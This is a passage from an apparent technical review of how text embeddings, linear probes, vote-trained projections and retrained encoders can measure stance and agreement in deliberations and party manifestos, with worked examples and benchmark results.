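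Each of the six news outlets in the polarisation study counted as either liberal or conservative, so erasing the outlet would give the two sides the same average embedding, and no linear model could then tell them apart. An analyst could hold partisanship fixed and remove only the differences between outlets on the same side, but couldn't tell from these data how much of the remaining gap is house style and how much is politics. Separating the two would require outlets that share a style but differ in politics, or writers who express the same view in both styles.

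Where the groups do overlap, the analyst needs stance labels for enough writers in each dialect to fit the eraser. With those labels, the analyst can also train a model to predict stance directly.

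## Reading stance from a frozen embedding

A program can learn from labels or votes which differences between embeddings to count and which to ignore. The encoder can stay frozen, which means that the embeddings don't change and only a small model on top of them learns.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe for stance takes an embedding x, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

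P(support) = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts w and b to raise the probabilities that the formula gives to the training texts' correct labels. The probe then classifies a new text as supportive if w · x + b is above zero. Only the text's position along the direction w affects the result, so two texts can be far apart in every other direction and still get the same label.

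A probe can therefore succeed where raw distance fails. Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates. The last one averages 3 for supporters of a policy and −3 for opponents, the other 767 average zero for both, and within each group all 768 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only the last coordinate classifies 99.9 percent of texts correctly. But a supporter's text is closer to a random supporter's text than to a random opponent's only about 64 percent of the time, because random differences in the other 767 coordinates often add up to more than the difference stance makes to the last one.

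### A map learned from votes

Blair and colleagues trained their readout on votes instead of stance labels. They multiply each embedding by a matrix L and measure distances between the results:

U(a, x) = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

The vector a is the embedding of a participant's own text, x is the embedding of a statement, and U estimates how much the participant likes the statement. L has 20 columns, so it turns each embedding into 20 numbers. This is the squared-distance model of voting again, with positions calculated from text. The probability that the participant prefers statement p to statement q is

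P(p over q) = σ(U(a, p) − U(a, q))

and training adjusts L to make the preferences in the votes as probable as possible.

The toy encoder for rent control placed text A at (4, 1), the opposing text B at (4, −1) and the agreeing text C at (1, 1). Without the map L, the squared distance from A is 4 to B and 9 to C, so the formula gives A's author less than a 1 percent chance of preferring C. If people like this author keep voting for texts like C, training L will shrink the first coordinate. If L keeps only the second coordinate, the squared distance is 4 to B and 0 to C, and the chance of preferring C rises to 98 percent.

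Blair and colleagues fitted a separate map for each of their 11 datasets, using vectors from Sentence-T5-XL, and tested it on participants whose votes were not used to fit it. Average accuracy on natural triplets was 77.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for raw cosine. On hard triplets, in which wording and stance conflict, it was 81.1 percent, compared with 48.3 percent, even though the maps were trained only on votes. In the earlier example about religion and politics, the participant's similarity to the reversed statement fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and similarity to the reworded one rose from 0.82 to 0.99. The maps use only information already in the frozen embeddings.

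Distances after the projection also follow the strength of people's opinions more closely. In the two abortion surveys, the rank correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.44 to 0.63 and from 0.42 to 0.72. In the chatbot survey, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. The clusters hardly improved, however. On the Remesh data, the average gap in approval between people's own cluster and the others rose from 5.6 to 6.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

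To see which parts of the formula matter, the researchers changed one at a time. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map, squared distance | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Small neural network in place of the linear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Separate maps for participants' texts and statements | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Inner product in place of distance | 77.9 | 73.3 |

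The neural network did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted the limited number of votes, so it might do better with a larger dataset. The three linear methods score within a point of each other on natural triplets, so the votes provide little evidence for using distance or a shared map. The evidence for both comes from the hard triplets, which involve no votes.

The maps can be fitted with few votes. With about 50 labelled triplets per topic, they were more accurate than a version of the encoder that Blair and colleagues had retrained for opinions in general, and accuracy levelled off near 1,000 triplets. A single participant who approves of 5 statements and rejects 10 provides 50 triplets, though a map fitted to one person's votes would probably work poorly for other people.

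### What 20 dimensions mean

Blair and colleagues tried maps with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 columns. Average accuracy rose until 20 and then levelled off. This suggests that a small part of the embedding is enough to predict votes, but it doesn't follow that people differ on 20 dimensions.

Some of the 20 dimensions may not describe differences between people. If everyone dislikes badly written statements, one dimension of the map can place those statements far from all the participants. That dimension improves the predictions even though the participants don't differ on it.

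Other dimensions may carry irrelevant variation that happens to correlate with votes. When the researchers fitted the maps on the retrained encoder instead, accuracy on natural triplets barely changed, at 78.0 percent, but accuracy on hard triplets rose to 87.4 percent. Most directions in the old and new maps matched well, but the worst-matched pair had an average cosine of only 0.17, so each map contained directions that were nearly absent from the other. Blair and colleagues suspect that these directions in the original maps reflected wording, which helps on ordinary votes and hurts on hard triplets.

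The number of columns also doesn't show how much each one contributes to distances. Suppose a map has 20 dimensions, and one direction stretches differences ten times as much as each of the other 19. If the texts vary equally along all of them, that direction accounts for 84 percent of the average squared distance, so the map is close to a single scale.

Three of the datasets are surveys with too few statements to reveal 20 dimensions, even if they exist. A participant's preference between two statements depends only on the participant's position along the line joining them, and a ranking of n statements can depend on at most n − 1 dimensions. The three surveys used 5, 6 and 10 statements, so their votes can involve at most 4, 5 and 9 dimensions respectively. The plateau at 20 is an average over these surveys and eight other datasets with 29 to 1,274 statements, and it could hide large differences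 between datasets.

### From one issue to another

Each map worked only for the conversation whose votes trained it. If a readout also worked on new issues, an analyst could train it once on old debates and apply it to a consultation with no votes.

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, tested this with linear probes on frozen language models. They used 25,492 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, each labelled as for, against or neutral. They tested the probes both on topics covered in training and on new topics. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages across the labels. Random guessing scores at most about 33.

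| Frozen model | Same topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 45.8 |
| BERT | 56.9 | 43.0 |
| ALBERT | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| ELECTRA | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| GloVe | 41.6 | 34.1 |

On new topics, the score fell by an average of 11.0 points across the eight models. Probes for grammatical properties of the same texts lost only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so new topics are especially hard for stance probes. GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context, fell almost to the level of guessing. BART was the best model on familiar topics but not on new ones, so a ranking on familiar topics doesn't carry over to new ones. All of these models are old, and none is a contrastively trained text encoder, so the loss may be smaller today.

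Waldis and colleagues attribute much of the loss to vocabulary that belongs to one topic. The form of the probe is a further obstacle, because the same text can support one target and oppose another. "We need stricter gun laws" supports gun control and opposes gun rights. Suppose an analyst gives a linear probe the embedding of the target, t, along with that of the text:

score = w · x + u · t + b

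Changing the target adds the same amount to every text's score. If a text calling for stricter laws scores higher than one calling for looser laws when the target is gun control, it also scores higher when the target is gun rights. Handling both targets requires a readout with a term that multiplies text and target, or an encoder that processes them together.

Hanley and Durumeric (2023) take the second route in *TATA*, which presents a model of the same name for unseen topics. They trained one component on 100,000 pairs of news passages to give similar embeddings to passages on the same topic. They trained another on labelled texts and their paraphrases to do the same for texts with the same stance, whatever the topic. They then froze both and trained a classifier that combined their outputs with a new encoding of the text and its target. On VAST, a standard dataset with thousands of topics,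 TATA reached a macro-F1 of 77.1 percent on topics absent from training, compared with 72.3 percent for the best earlier model. However, DeBERTa, a newer general encoder, reached 75.5 percent without either special component, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. TATA was also much better at recognising neutral texts (F1 of 90.5) than supportive (69.5) or opposing ones (71.1).

Current language models do only slightly better on this dataset. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several on the full VAST test set in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*. GPT-5.6, given only instructions and label definitions, scored 78.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.5. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on VAST's training data, scored 79.9. The labels may limit further progress, since Hanley and Durumeric note that VAST's annotators agreed with each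 other only 75 percent of the time.

The order changed on Chinese conversations, where every test target was new. GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 percent and the fine-tuned Qwen model 60.9. Fine-tuning on labels from other issues evidently didn't make up for the smaller model's weaker comprehension of the conversations. But the two tests also differ in language and format, so the new targets can't explain the whole difference.

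*TwiUSD* (2025) includes an especially hard test, in which eight methods were trained to detect Twitter users' stance on Donald Trump and then tested on stance on Joe Biden. Their average F1 scores ranged from 34.9 to 48.4 percent. American partisans who praise one of these men usually attack the other, so a model that has learned to treat Republican vocabulary as a sign of support will often mistake opposition to Biden for support. Ideology classifiers have similar trouble with unfamiliar material. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), which draws on 12 datasets, concludes that it is hard to teach a model to recognise political leaning across topics and kinds of text.

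A cross-topic score also depends on how difficult the new topic is. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with Arabic tweets. In one track, systems were trained on topics that included women's empowerment and tested on women driving. In the other, the test topics were electric cars and a reform of the school year, both unrelated to the training topics. The best score was 0.90 on the related topic and 0.94 on the unrelated ones. Seventy percent of the tweets about the school reform opposed it, often bluntly, while those about women driving were evenly split and often sarcastic or conditional. The organisers suggest that such differences explain the result but couldn't separate their effects. The encoders the organisers fine-tuned scored between 0.54 and 0.72.

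A few labels from the new topic can help. The method in *MLSD* (2025) uses a small number of them and improved six existing stance models. Even on a familiar topic, though, a readout may fail on a different kind of text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes an attempt to reuse its stance classifiers, built for human-written posts, on claims about abortion generated by the chatbot Grok. Many of the claims were neutral, and the paper reports that the classifiers were inadequate for them.

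### Controls for a stance probe

A probe can predict stance labels from anything that correlates with them, including sentiment. Suppose 80 percent of a tram line's supporters write cheerfully and 80 percent of its opponents write angrily. A probe that detects only tone will classify 80 percent of their posts correctly. An analyst then applies the same probe to posts about the statement that climate change is a real concern. People who agree tend to sound alarmed. If 70 percent of them write in a negative tone and 60 percent of those who disagree write in a positive one, the probe is right about 30 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is 35 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

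*Stance Detection on Social Media* (AlDayel and Magdy, 2020) gives a real example from SemEval-2016, a widely used collection of tweets. One writer says how fun it is to have younger friends who are expecting babies and adds the hashtag "#chooselife". The tone is positive, but the writer opposes legal abortion. A probe that has learned the hashtag gets this tweet right and one that has learned tone gets it wrong, but neither would be useful on the texts about the tram line. Only about 35 percent of the tweets in favour of their target had a positive sentiment, so tone alone can't explain high accuracy across this dataset, though it could on a single target. An analyst can check for this by separately scoring the texts whose tone and stance conflict, since the tone probe would get all the tram line texts of this kind wrong.

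A bag-of-words baseline, which uses only word counts, shows how much the embedding captures beyond vocabulary. It has to train on the same texts as the probe, because its strength varies between datasets. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compares the two on classifying types of question, not stance. In English, the best probe scored 97.3 percent and the best word-count model 83.6. In Arabic, the probe scored 85.7 percent, which would have looked like a success if the word-count model hadn't scored 97.4.

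A topic-only baseline predicts the most common stance on each topic without looking at the text. By Hanley and Durumeric's count, the SemEval-2016 data contain 335 tweets that agree that climate change is a real concern and 26 that disagree, while 464 oppose atheism and 124 favour it. If we leave out neutral tweets, choosing the majority side for each of the six targets is right 74.5 percent of the time. Since an embedding nearly always reveals the topic, a probe could reach that figure without detecting anybody's stance. When Hanley and Durumeric removed the passage from the input to TATA's topic component, F1 on new topics fell to 18.4 percent, and the model nearly always answered "neutral". This shows that the model used the passage, though "neutral" is also the sensible answer for an empty text.

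The opposite control hides the target and keeps the text. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) recounts earlier work in which a model that never saw the target matched or beat models that did on many stance datasets. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) gives an example in which BERT's prediction stayed the same when the target changed. Some texts make their stance obvious without the target, so ignoring it isn't always a fault. The most informative test texts are therefore those that take different sides on different targets. On such texts in VAST, TATA's accuracy was 60.3 percent, compared with 73.0 percent on sarcastic texts.

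Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether its flexibility alone explains its accuracy. With 768 coordinates and 700 training texts, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training texts doesn't show that the embedding encodes stance. A probe retrained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on held-out texts. In a stricter version, the analyst assigns each of 100 authors a random side, labels all their posts with it, and splits each author's posts between the training and test sets. If the probe can still predict the random sides, it is recognising authors, and it could have done the same with the real labels. As another control, Waldis and colleagues replaced the trained language model with one whose parameters were random. Performance dropped significantly, so the original probes depended on what the models had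 learned from text.

Putting all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set prevents a model from predicting stance by recognising the author. Topics need to be split the same way, which is harder because one topic can have different names. A split based on exact wording could put "gun control" in the training set and "stricter gun laws" in the test set. Before testing on SemEval-2016 targets, Hanley and Durumeric removed 30 examples on the same topics from their other training data.

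The projection learned from votes needs controls of this kind too. Blair and colleagues split their data by participant, but everyone in a given survey rated the same few statements. The projection could therefore learn which statements are popular and rank them the same way for each new participant, whatever that person had written. Knowing which statements are popular can't directly help with the rewritten statements in hard triplets. But if four fifths of the participants were on one side, a projection that always favoured that side would pass about four fifths of the hard triplets. Scoring the minority's triplets separately would expose such a projection, because it would fail nearly all of them.

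## Retraining encoders so that distance follows agreement

A readout learned from votes works only for the conversation that supplied the votes. Retraining the encoder is more ambitious because it aims to make plain cosine similarity follow agreement even on topics where nobody has voted. Researchers usually retrain on triplets made up of an anchor text, a text that should be close to it and a text that should be farther away. What the encoder learns depends on how they decide which text should be closer. They have based this decision on the structure of online debates, records of how people voted, and opinions that language models write on request.

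### Arguments for and against a claim

In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) retrained an encoder on arguments for and against controversial claims. The arguments came from Kialo, a debate website where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a claim and to each other's arguments. The researchers treated an argument as agreeing with the claim it supports and disagreeing with the claim it opposes, and they treated two arguments for the same claim as agreeing with each other.

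They retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns small matrices to add to some of them. The retrained encoder measured similarity of meaning almost as well as the original. Its correlation with human scores on a standard benchmark was at least 0.80, compared with 0.83 before retraining. Retraining every parameter instead lowered the correlation to 0.63 or less.

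The new encoder, StanceAware-SBERT, handles simple reversals well. In an example that tomaarsen added to its documentation in *Update safetensors keys; update README usage*, "I love pineapple on pizza" has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with "I like pineapple on pizza" and 0.57 with "I hate pineapple on pizza". The researchers searched tweets by members of Congress for those closest to "Abortion is healthcare". Democrats posted 76 percent of the tweets found with the original encoder and 91 percent of those found with the retrained one.

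The improvement was much smaller on deliberation data. Blair and colleagues tested the encoder on their 11 datasets, where it ranked 58.5 percent of natural triplets correctly, compared with 57.8 percent for all-mpnet-base-v2 without retraining. Accuracy rose from 58.5 to 64.8 percent on campus protests and from 54.4 to 68.1 percent on Seattle's minimum wage, but a fall from 60.4 to 36.4 percent on chatbot personalisation offset most of the gains in the average. Without that survey, the average would have risen from 57.6 to 60.7 percent.

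A score of 36.4 percent means that similarity usually contradicted people's ratings. The chatbot survey has only six statements, so an encoder that places one unpopular statement close to most participants' texts gets many comparisons wrong at once. The large gain on Seattle's minimum wage also calls for caution, because that conversation had only 13 participants.

A more basic limitation is that the Kialo training pairs include no votes. Two arguments for legal cannabis count as agreeing even if one appeals to private freedom and the other to tax revenue, though many people who accept one would reject the other.

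### Beliefs held by the same people

Voting records show directly which opinions people hold together. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) used them to build what they call a belief space. The records come from Debate.org, a mostly American website where two users argued for and against a proposition and others recorded which side they agreed with.

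The data run from 2007 to 2018. Lee and colleagues counted the debaters as voters too, dropped ties, and used GPT-4 to remove titles that don't express a belief, such as "Batman vs. Spiderman". This left 59,986 titles and more than 190,000 votes by 40,280 users, an average of slightly under five votes each. They built the triplets as follows:

1. Turn each vote into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified". A vote against gives the same sentence with "disagree".
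2. Take one such belief as the anchor and sample up to five positive examples from the other beliefs of users who hold it. The more users share a belief with the anchor, the more likely it is to be chosen.
3. Sample up to five negative examples. These are either the anchor's direct opposite or beliefs of users who voted the opposite way.
4. Combine every positive with every negative, which gives up to 25 triplets per anchor and about 1.35 million for training.

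For an anchor a, a positive p and a negative q, the loss is

loss = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − q‖ + 5, 0)

The triplet loss reaches zero once the negative is at least 5 units farther from the anchor than the positive is. One person's unusual combination of beliefs has little effect, because the same pair of beliefs can appear as a positive in many triplets and as a negative in a few. The distance between two beliefs therefore comes to depend on how often people hold both.

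Lee and colleagues retrained a version of Sentence-BERT on four fifths of the debates and tested it on triplets from the rest. The share of triplets in which the positive was closer than the negative rose from 0.376 to 0.674. On the training triplets it reached 0.946, which means that much of what the encoder learned applied only to the debates it had trained on. The encoder's correlation with human scores of similarity in meaning fell from 0.877 to 0.718, a larger drop than LoRA training on Kialo arguments caused.

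### A score below one half

Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.376 means that the original encoder usually placed the negative closer to the anchor than the positive. The likely reason is that the negative can be the anchor's direct opposite. "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified" differs by one word from the same sentence with "disagree". A typical positive, such as agreement that same-sex marriage should be legal, has a different subject and shares little with the anchor besides the opening words. An encoder that responds mainly to subject and wording will nearly always get such a triplet wrong.

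By a rough calculation, recognising direct opposites could account for about 25 of the 30 points gained through retraining. If direct opposites made up about a quarter of the negatives, an encoder that failed every triplet containing one and guessed on the rest would score 0.376. If it then learned from retraining only that a statement and its direct opposite belong far apart, it would get that quarter right and still guess on the rest, for a score of about 0.62. Under these assumptions, the retrained encoder's actual accuracy on the other triplets, which test whether it captures which beliefs people hold together, would be about 57 percent. Separate scores for the two kinds of negatives would show how much of the gain came from opposites, but Lee and colleagues give only the combined score.

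### Users in the belief space

Lee and colleagues placed each user at the average of the vectors for that user's beliefs. In a plot of the first two principal components, Democrats and Republicans overlapped before retraining and formed separate clusters afterward, as did Christians and atheists. Users had reported their party and religion in their profiles, but the training data included neither, so the encoder must have learned the division from votes on individual propositions.

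The plots probably exaggerate the contrast. Before retraining, the belief vectors divided most clearly between sentences with "agree" and sentences with "disagree". The original vectors could therefore have differed by party in ways that the two plotted components didn't show. A probe trained to predict party from the original vectors would be a fairer comparison.

Users had also stated their positions on 48 issues. For each issue, Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the average supporter and the average opponent. This distance had a correlation of 0.627 with the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans in favour. Gay marriage, abortion and euthanasia had some of the largest distances, while a smoking ban, term limits and free trade had some of the smallest.

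A map that placed people only by party would also produce such a correlation. Imagined as a line, this map would have every Democrat at −1 and an equal number of Republicans at 1. If 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans support a proposal, its supporters average −0.6 and its opponents 0.6, a distance of 1.2. If the shares are 55 and 45 percent, the distance is only 0.2. The result is therefore good evidence that the space reflects party, but weak evidence that it captures differences between people of the same party.

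A harder test is to predict a user's vote on a new debate. The program embeds the debate's title once with "agree" and once with "disagree", then picks whichever version is closer to the user's average position. The users had about 11 earlier votes each.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Sentence-BERT | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Original Sentence-BERT | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Always the majority side | 0.532 | 0.347 |
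| Random choice | 0.499 | 0.499 |

Retraining added 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, far less than one might expect from the triplet scores. The original encoder had a lower macro-F1, which means its performance was less balanced across the two answers. Since its vectors cluster by "agree" and "disagree", it may have relied partly on predicting that people who usually voted for propositions would do so again.

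When Lee and colleagues excluded the test users from the training data, accuracy was 0.567. That test used far fewer people, so the figure isn't strictly comparable, but it leaves unclear whether the retrained encoder beats the original for people outside its training data, who are the more relevant case for a new consultation.

The predictions were more reliable, however, when the two sides of a debate differed more in their distance from the user. When both sides were about equally far away, the user chose the closer one about half the time. When the farther side was about two and a half times as far away as the closer one, the user chose the closer one almost every time. Debates about religion and philosophy were easier to predict than those about sports and games, largely because the differences in distance were greater. An analyst could therefore use only the predictions for debates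 where the difference is large. Lee and colleagues call the relative difference in distance "relative dissonance", after the psychological theory that people avoid beliefs that clash with those they already hold. But their data include votes and no measure of discomfort, and people could choose the closer side for many other reasons.

### Conflict and shared supporters

An encoder trained on the Debate.org triplets learns two kinds of relation. The first is conflict between two statements, such as agreeing and disagreeing that abortion is morally justified. This conflict is clear from the wording and exists in any country. The second is that the same people tend to hold two beliefs on different subjects. In the retrained space, for example, belief in God lies near opposition to abortion. The meaning of "God exists" implies no position on abortion law, so an encoder can learn this link only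 from people, or from texts that reflect which beliefs people hold together.

Learning which statements conflict may be enough for a discussion of a single proposal. But if one participant in a consultation writes only about taxes and another only about refugees, their statements can't conflict. Judging whether the two are likely to be allies requires knowing which views on taxes and refugees go together in that population.

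Such links may not hold in other countries. Suppose religious voters in some country favour generous welfare benefits and secular voters oppose them. An encoder trained on American votes might place a religious participant who wants higher benefits between the two camps, even though that participant is typical of religious voters there. The links seem fairly stable over time on the same website, since an encoder trained on debates up to October 2015 still predicted votes in later debates with an accuracy of 0.574. But this result doesn't show whether they hold in other countries, where Lee and colleagues warn that the clusters may look different.

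Votes alone weren't enough to build the map either. Without using the text, Lee and colleagues built a network that linked two beliefs whenever the same user held both. The network had 21,470 disconnected pieces, and beliefs about God or abortion were scattered across its communities. Two debates with nearly the same title counted as unrelated unless they had voters in common, and a new debate couldn't be placed in the network until people voted on it. An encoder can use the wording to place a new title near old ones with a similar meaning, and the votes help determine what else lies nearby.

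### Preference tuning

Blair and colleagues train an encoder only on stance, without votes, using a method they call decorrelated preference tuning. They collected 2,000 political and social issues, partly from Kialo, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, covering the range of views. GPT-4o then rewrote each opinion twice to make a hard triplet.

For an opinion a, its agreeing version p and its opposing version q, the loss is

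loss = log(1 + exp(−[cos(a, p) − cos(a, q)]))

The term in brackets is the cosine margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows. They again used LoRA. For the encoder Sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and 46 training steps were enough, and training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Using the standard contrastive loss instead changed average accuracy on natural triplets by at most 0.1 points.

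Retraining should help if it reduces the weight on the nuisance part of the cosine margin relative to the preference part. Let λ be the weight on the nuisance part, with λ = 1 for ordinary cosine. In the earlier example, the preference part was 0.16 in favour of the right statement and the nuisance part was 0.18 against it, so the margin is 0.16 − 0.18λ.

| λ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.703 |
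| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.659 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| −1 | 0.34 | 0.538 |

Blair and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that among triplets with the same preference components, the nuisance part never favours the agreeing statement on average, and sometimes favours the opposing one. Then every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower average loss than ordinary cosine.

The proof is based on how the average loss changes with λ. For each triplet, the margin is linear in λ and the loss is a convex (upward-curving) function of the margin, so the average loss is also convex in λ. Its slope at λ = 0 is the average of the product of the nuisance part and a negative number that depends only on the preference part. This slope is positive because the nuisance part averages zero or less whatever the preference components are, and for some of them it averages less than zero. A convex curve that is rising at 0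 keeps rising, so the loss at λ = 1 is higher than at any point between 0 and 1.

The last row of the table shows that the loss keeps falling when λ becomes negative, because in hard triplets shared wording is a reliable sign of disagreement. An encoder trained for too long would learn to push apart people who use the same words, although in real deliberations such people agree more often than not. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early. They chose the learning rate and the number of triplets on validation data, apparently from the same deliberation datasets, so they used real votes to help decide how far to train, even though the training texts were synthetic.

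### What the tuning changed

Accuracy rose for all four encoders. The figures are percentages, before and after tuning.

| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.3 → 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 26.7 → 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 → 61.1 | 6.3 → 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 8.2 → 27.4 |

The gains on hard triplets are large partly because the test has the same form as the training data. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both using the same instructions, although the test rewrites started from real participants' texts. The gains on natural triplets, which come from real votes, are much smaller. Among the 442 test participants, the tuned Sentence-T5-XL did better than the original for 52 percent and worse for 31 percent, with an average gain of 2.0 percentage points per person. The improvement is very unlikely to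 be due to chance, but most participants would hardly notice it.

Tuned Sentence-T5-XL also scored higher on natural triplets than StanceAware-SBERT, 68.6 against 58.5 percent, but most of that gap comes from the encoders they started from. When Blair and colleagues tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder StanceAware-SBERT is built on, it scored 58.6 percent. Tuning this encoder on synthetic triplets therefore gave practically the same average result as tuning it on Kialo arguments.

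They also had GPT-4o write easier versions to find out which feature of the triplets mattered. An easy agreeing version keeps nearly all the original's words, and an easy opposing version replaces most of them. All figures are percentages for Sentence-T5-XL.

| Agreeing version | Opposing version | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Same words | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Same words | Same words | 66.8 | 78.9 |
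| New words | New words | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Same words | New words | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| No tuning | No tuning | 65.2 | 48.3 |

The triplets in the fourth row reward an encoder for following shared wording. If tuning only changed the weight on the nuisance part, training on these triplets should have lowered accuracy on hard triplets, but it rose by 23 points. Tuning must therefore also strengthen the part of the vector that carries stance, which the theorem holds fixed. The conflict between wording and stance still matters, because only the fully hard triplets raised accuracy on natural triplets by more than two points.

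A language model may make mistakes when it writes the reverse of an opinion. Blair and colleagues simulated such mistakes by swapping the agreeing and opposing versions in some triplets. Swapping 10 percent of the triplets left natural accuracy almost unchanged and lowered hard accuracy from 80.0 to 77.1 percent. Swapping 30 percent lowered hard accuracy to 64.1 percent. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked about as well as those by GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model.

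These checks can't show whether synthetic opinions resemble those of real participants. People often write incomplete thoughts, support a policy with reservations or hold views that don't fit on a scale from for to against. The triplets always contrast an opinion with its reversal, so they give an encoder little training in telling strong support from mild. When GPT-4o sorted the tuned encoder's remaining errors, it attributed 17 percent to subtle differences in values and 61 percent to surface similarity, the problem the tuning is meant to address.

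### Grouping participants in a deliberation

Deliberation platforms have to decide who should talk to whom and which comments to show, and check whether any view is missing. Blair and colleagues cite research that found discussions went best in groups with moderate disagreement. Organisers often assign people at random or balance groups by age, sex and similar traits, which are a rough substitute for their views. An embedding whose distances followed agreement would let organisers balance the views themselves before anyone voted.

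The tuned encoder isn't yet accurate enough to identify camps. When Blair and colleagues used it to repeat their clustering of Remesh participants, people approved of comments from their own cluster 6.7 percentage points more often than comments from other clusters, compared with 5.6 points for the original encoder. An organiser who seated two people from each cluster at every table would get slightly more disagreement than with random seating, but couldn't be confident that both sides of the issue were present.

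Grouping also requires comparisons between people, which triplet accuracy doesn't test. Each triplet records only which of two statements one person prefers. Suppose someone writes in an unusual style, and this adds 0.3 to the distance from their text to every statement. Their ranking of the statements stays the same, and so does triplet accuracy, but they now look like an outlier.

Such an error can change which statement a platform selects to represent the participants. The k-median rule minimises the participants' total distance to their nearest selected statement. The k-center rule minimises the largest of these distances, to protect whoever is worst represented. In the invented example below, the platform selects either statement X or statement Y to represent two participants.

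| | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second participant | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| First participant, with 0.3 added for style | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Without the style effect, both rules select Y. Its total distance is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for X, and its largest distance is 0.4, compared with 0.6. With the style effect, k-median still selects Y, because its total distance is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for X. But k-center switches to X, because the largest distance is now 0.7 for Y and 0.6 for X. The first participant gets a better result just by writing differently. If style multiplied the distances instead of adding to them, it could change the choice under k-median too.

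Some evidence suggests that tuning makes the size of distances more meaningful. In the three surveys with ratings from 0 to 6, the rank correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.44 to 0.61, from 0.42 to 0.54 and from 0.25 to 0.39. These correlations pool all participants, so they involve comparisons between people, but they are too low to justify treating a given distance as the same level of approval for everyone.

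Blair and colleagues also suggest using distances to check how well a statement written by a language model represents a group. This is riskier than using them to sort statements that people wrote for each other. A program that generated many candidates and kept the one closest to the group's texts would favour those that repeat the group's phrases, whether or not they agree with the group. Asking some members of the group to vote on the chosen statement would catch this mistake.

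For most platforms, the retrained encoder is therefore most useful at the start of a conversation, when it can choose a varied first set of statements to show. A poor choice does little harm because participants still vote. Once about 50 labelled triplets are available, a map learned from the conversation's own votes predicts preferences better than the encoder does. Even then, Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on the distances.

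## Placing parties and politicians by embedding what they write

A party publishes thousands of sentences at every election, whereas a participant in a consultation may write only one. An encoder that often misplaces single opinions can still place a party well, because errors that vary from sentence to sentence mostly cancel out in an average. As with dialect, averaging doesn't remove errors that recur throughout a party's texts, such as those caused by its favourite subjects or its role in government.

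### Adding up labelled sentences

The Manifesto Project has collected more than 3,200 election manifestos from many countries, and its annotators assign each sentence to a category in a fixed codebook. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, used these categories to train encoders that label a sentence as right, left or other. They then calculated a manifesto's position from the number of sentences with each label:

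position = (R − L) / (R + L + O)

A manifesto with 300 right-wing sentences, 200 left-wing ones and 500 others scores 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

They trained on 1,005 manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested on 147 from 2019 to 2023. The positions predicted with all-mpnet-base-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those based on the annotators' labels. Before any such training, this encoder had failed nearly all the hard triplets. On a cultural scale from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist, the best correlations were 0.83 to 0.84.

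The models did much worse on single sentences. They mislabelled over 30 percent of the sentences annotators had marked left or right, often because they chose "other". If a model labels 30 percent of the sentences on each side "other", the manifesto above scores 0.07 instead of 0.1. Every other manifesto's score shrinks by the same proportion, so the order of the parties stays the same. Rank correlation therefore does not detect this error, which would matter to somebody measuring how far apart two parties are.

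All the test manifestos came from countries in the training data. Parties rarely change sides between elections, so a useful baseline would give each party its score from the previous election. The formula also mixes position with emphasis. A manifesto with 100 right-wing sentences and 900 neutral ones scores 0.1, and one with 500 of each scores 0.5, even if the right-wing sentences in both are equally radical.

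### From embeddings to a scale

Without labels, an analyst has to derive positions from where the embeddings lie. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each author's texts.
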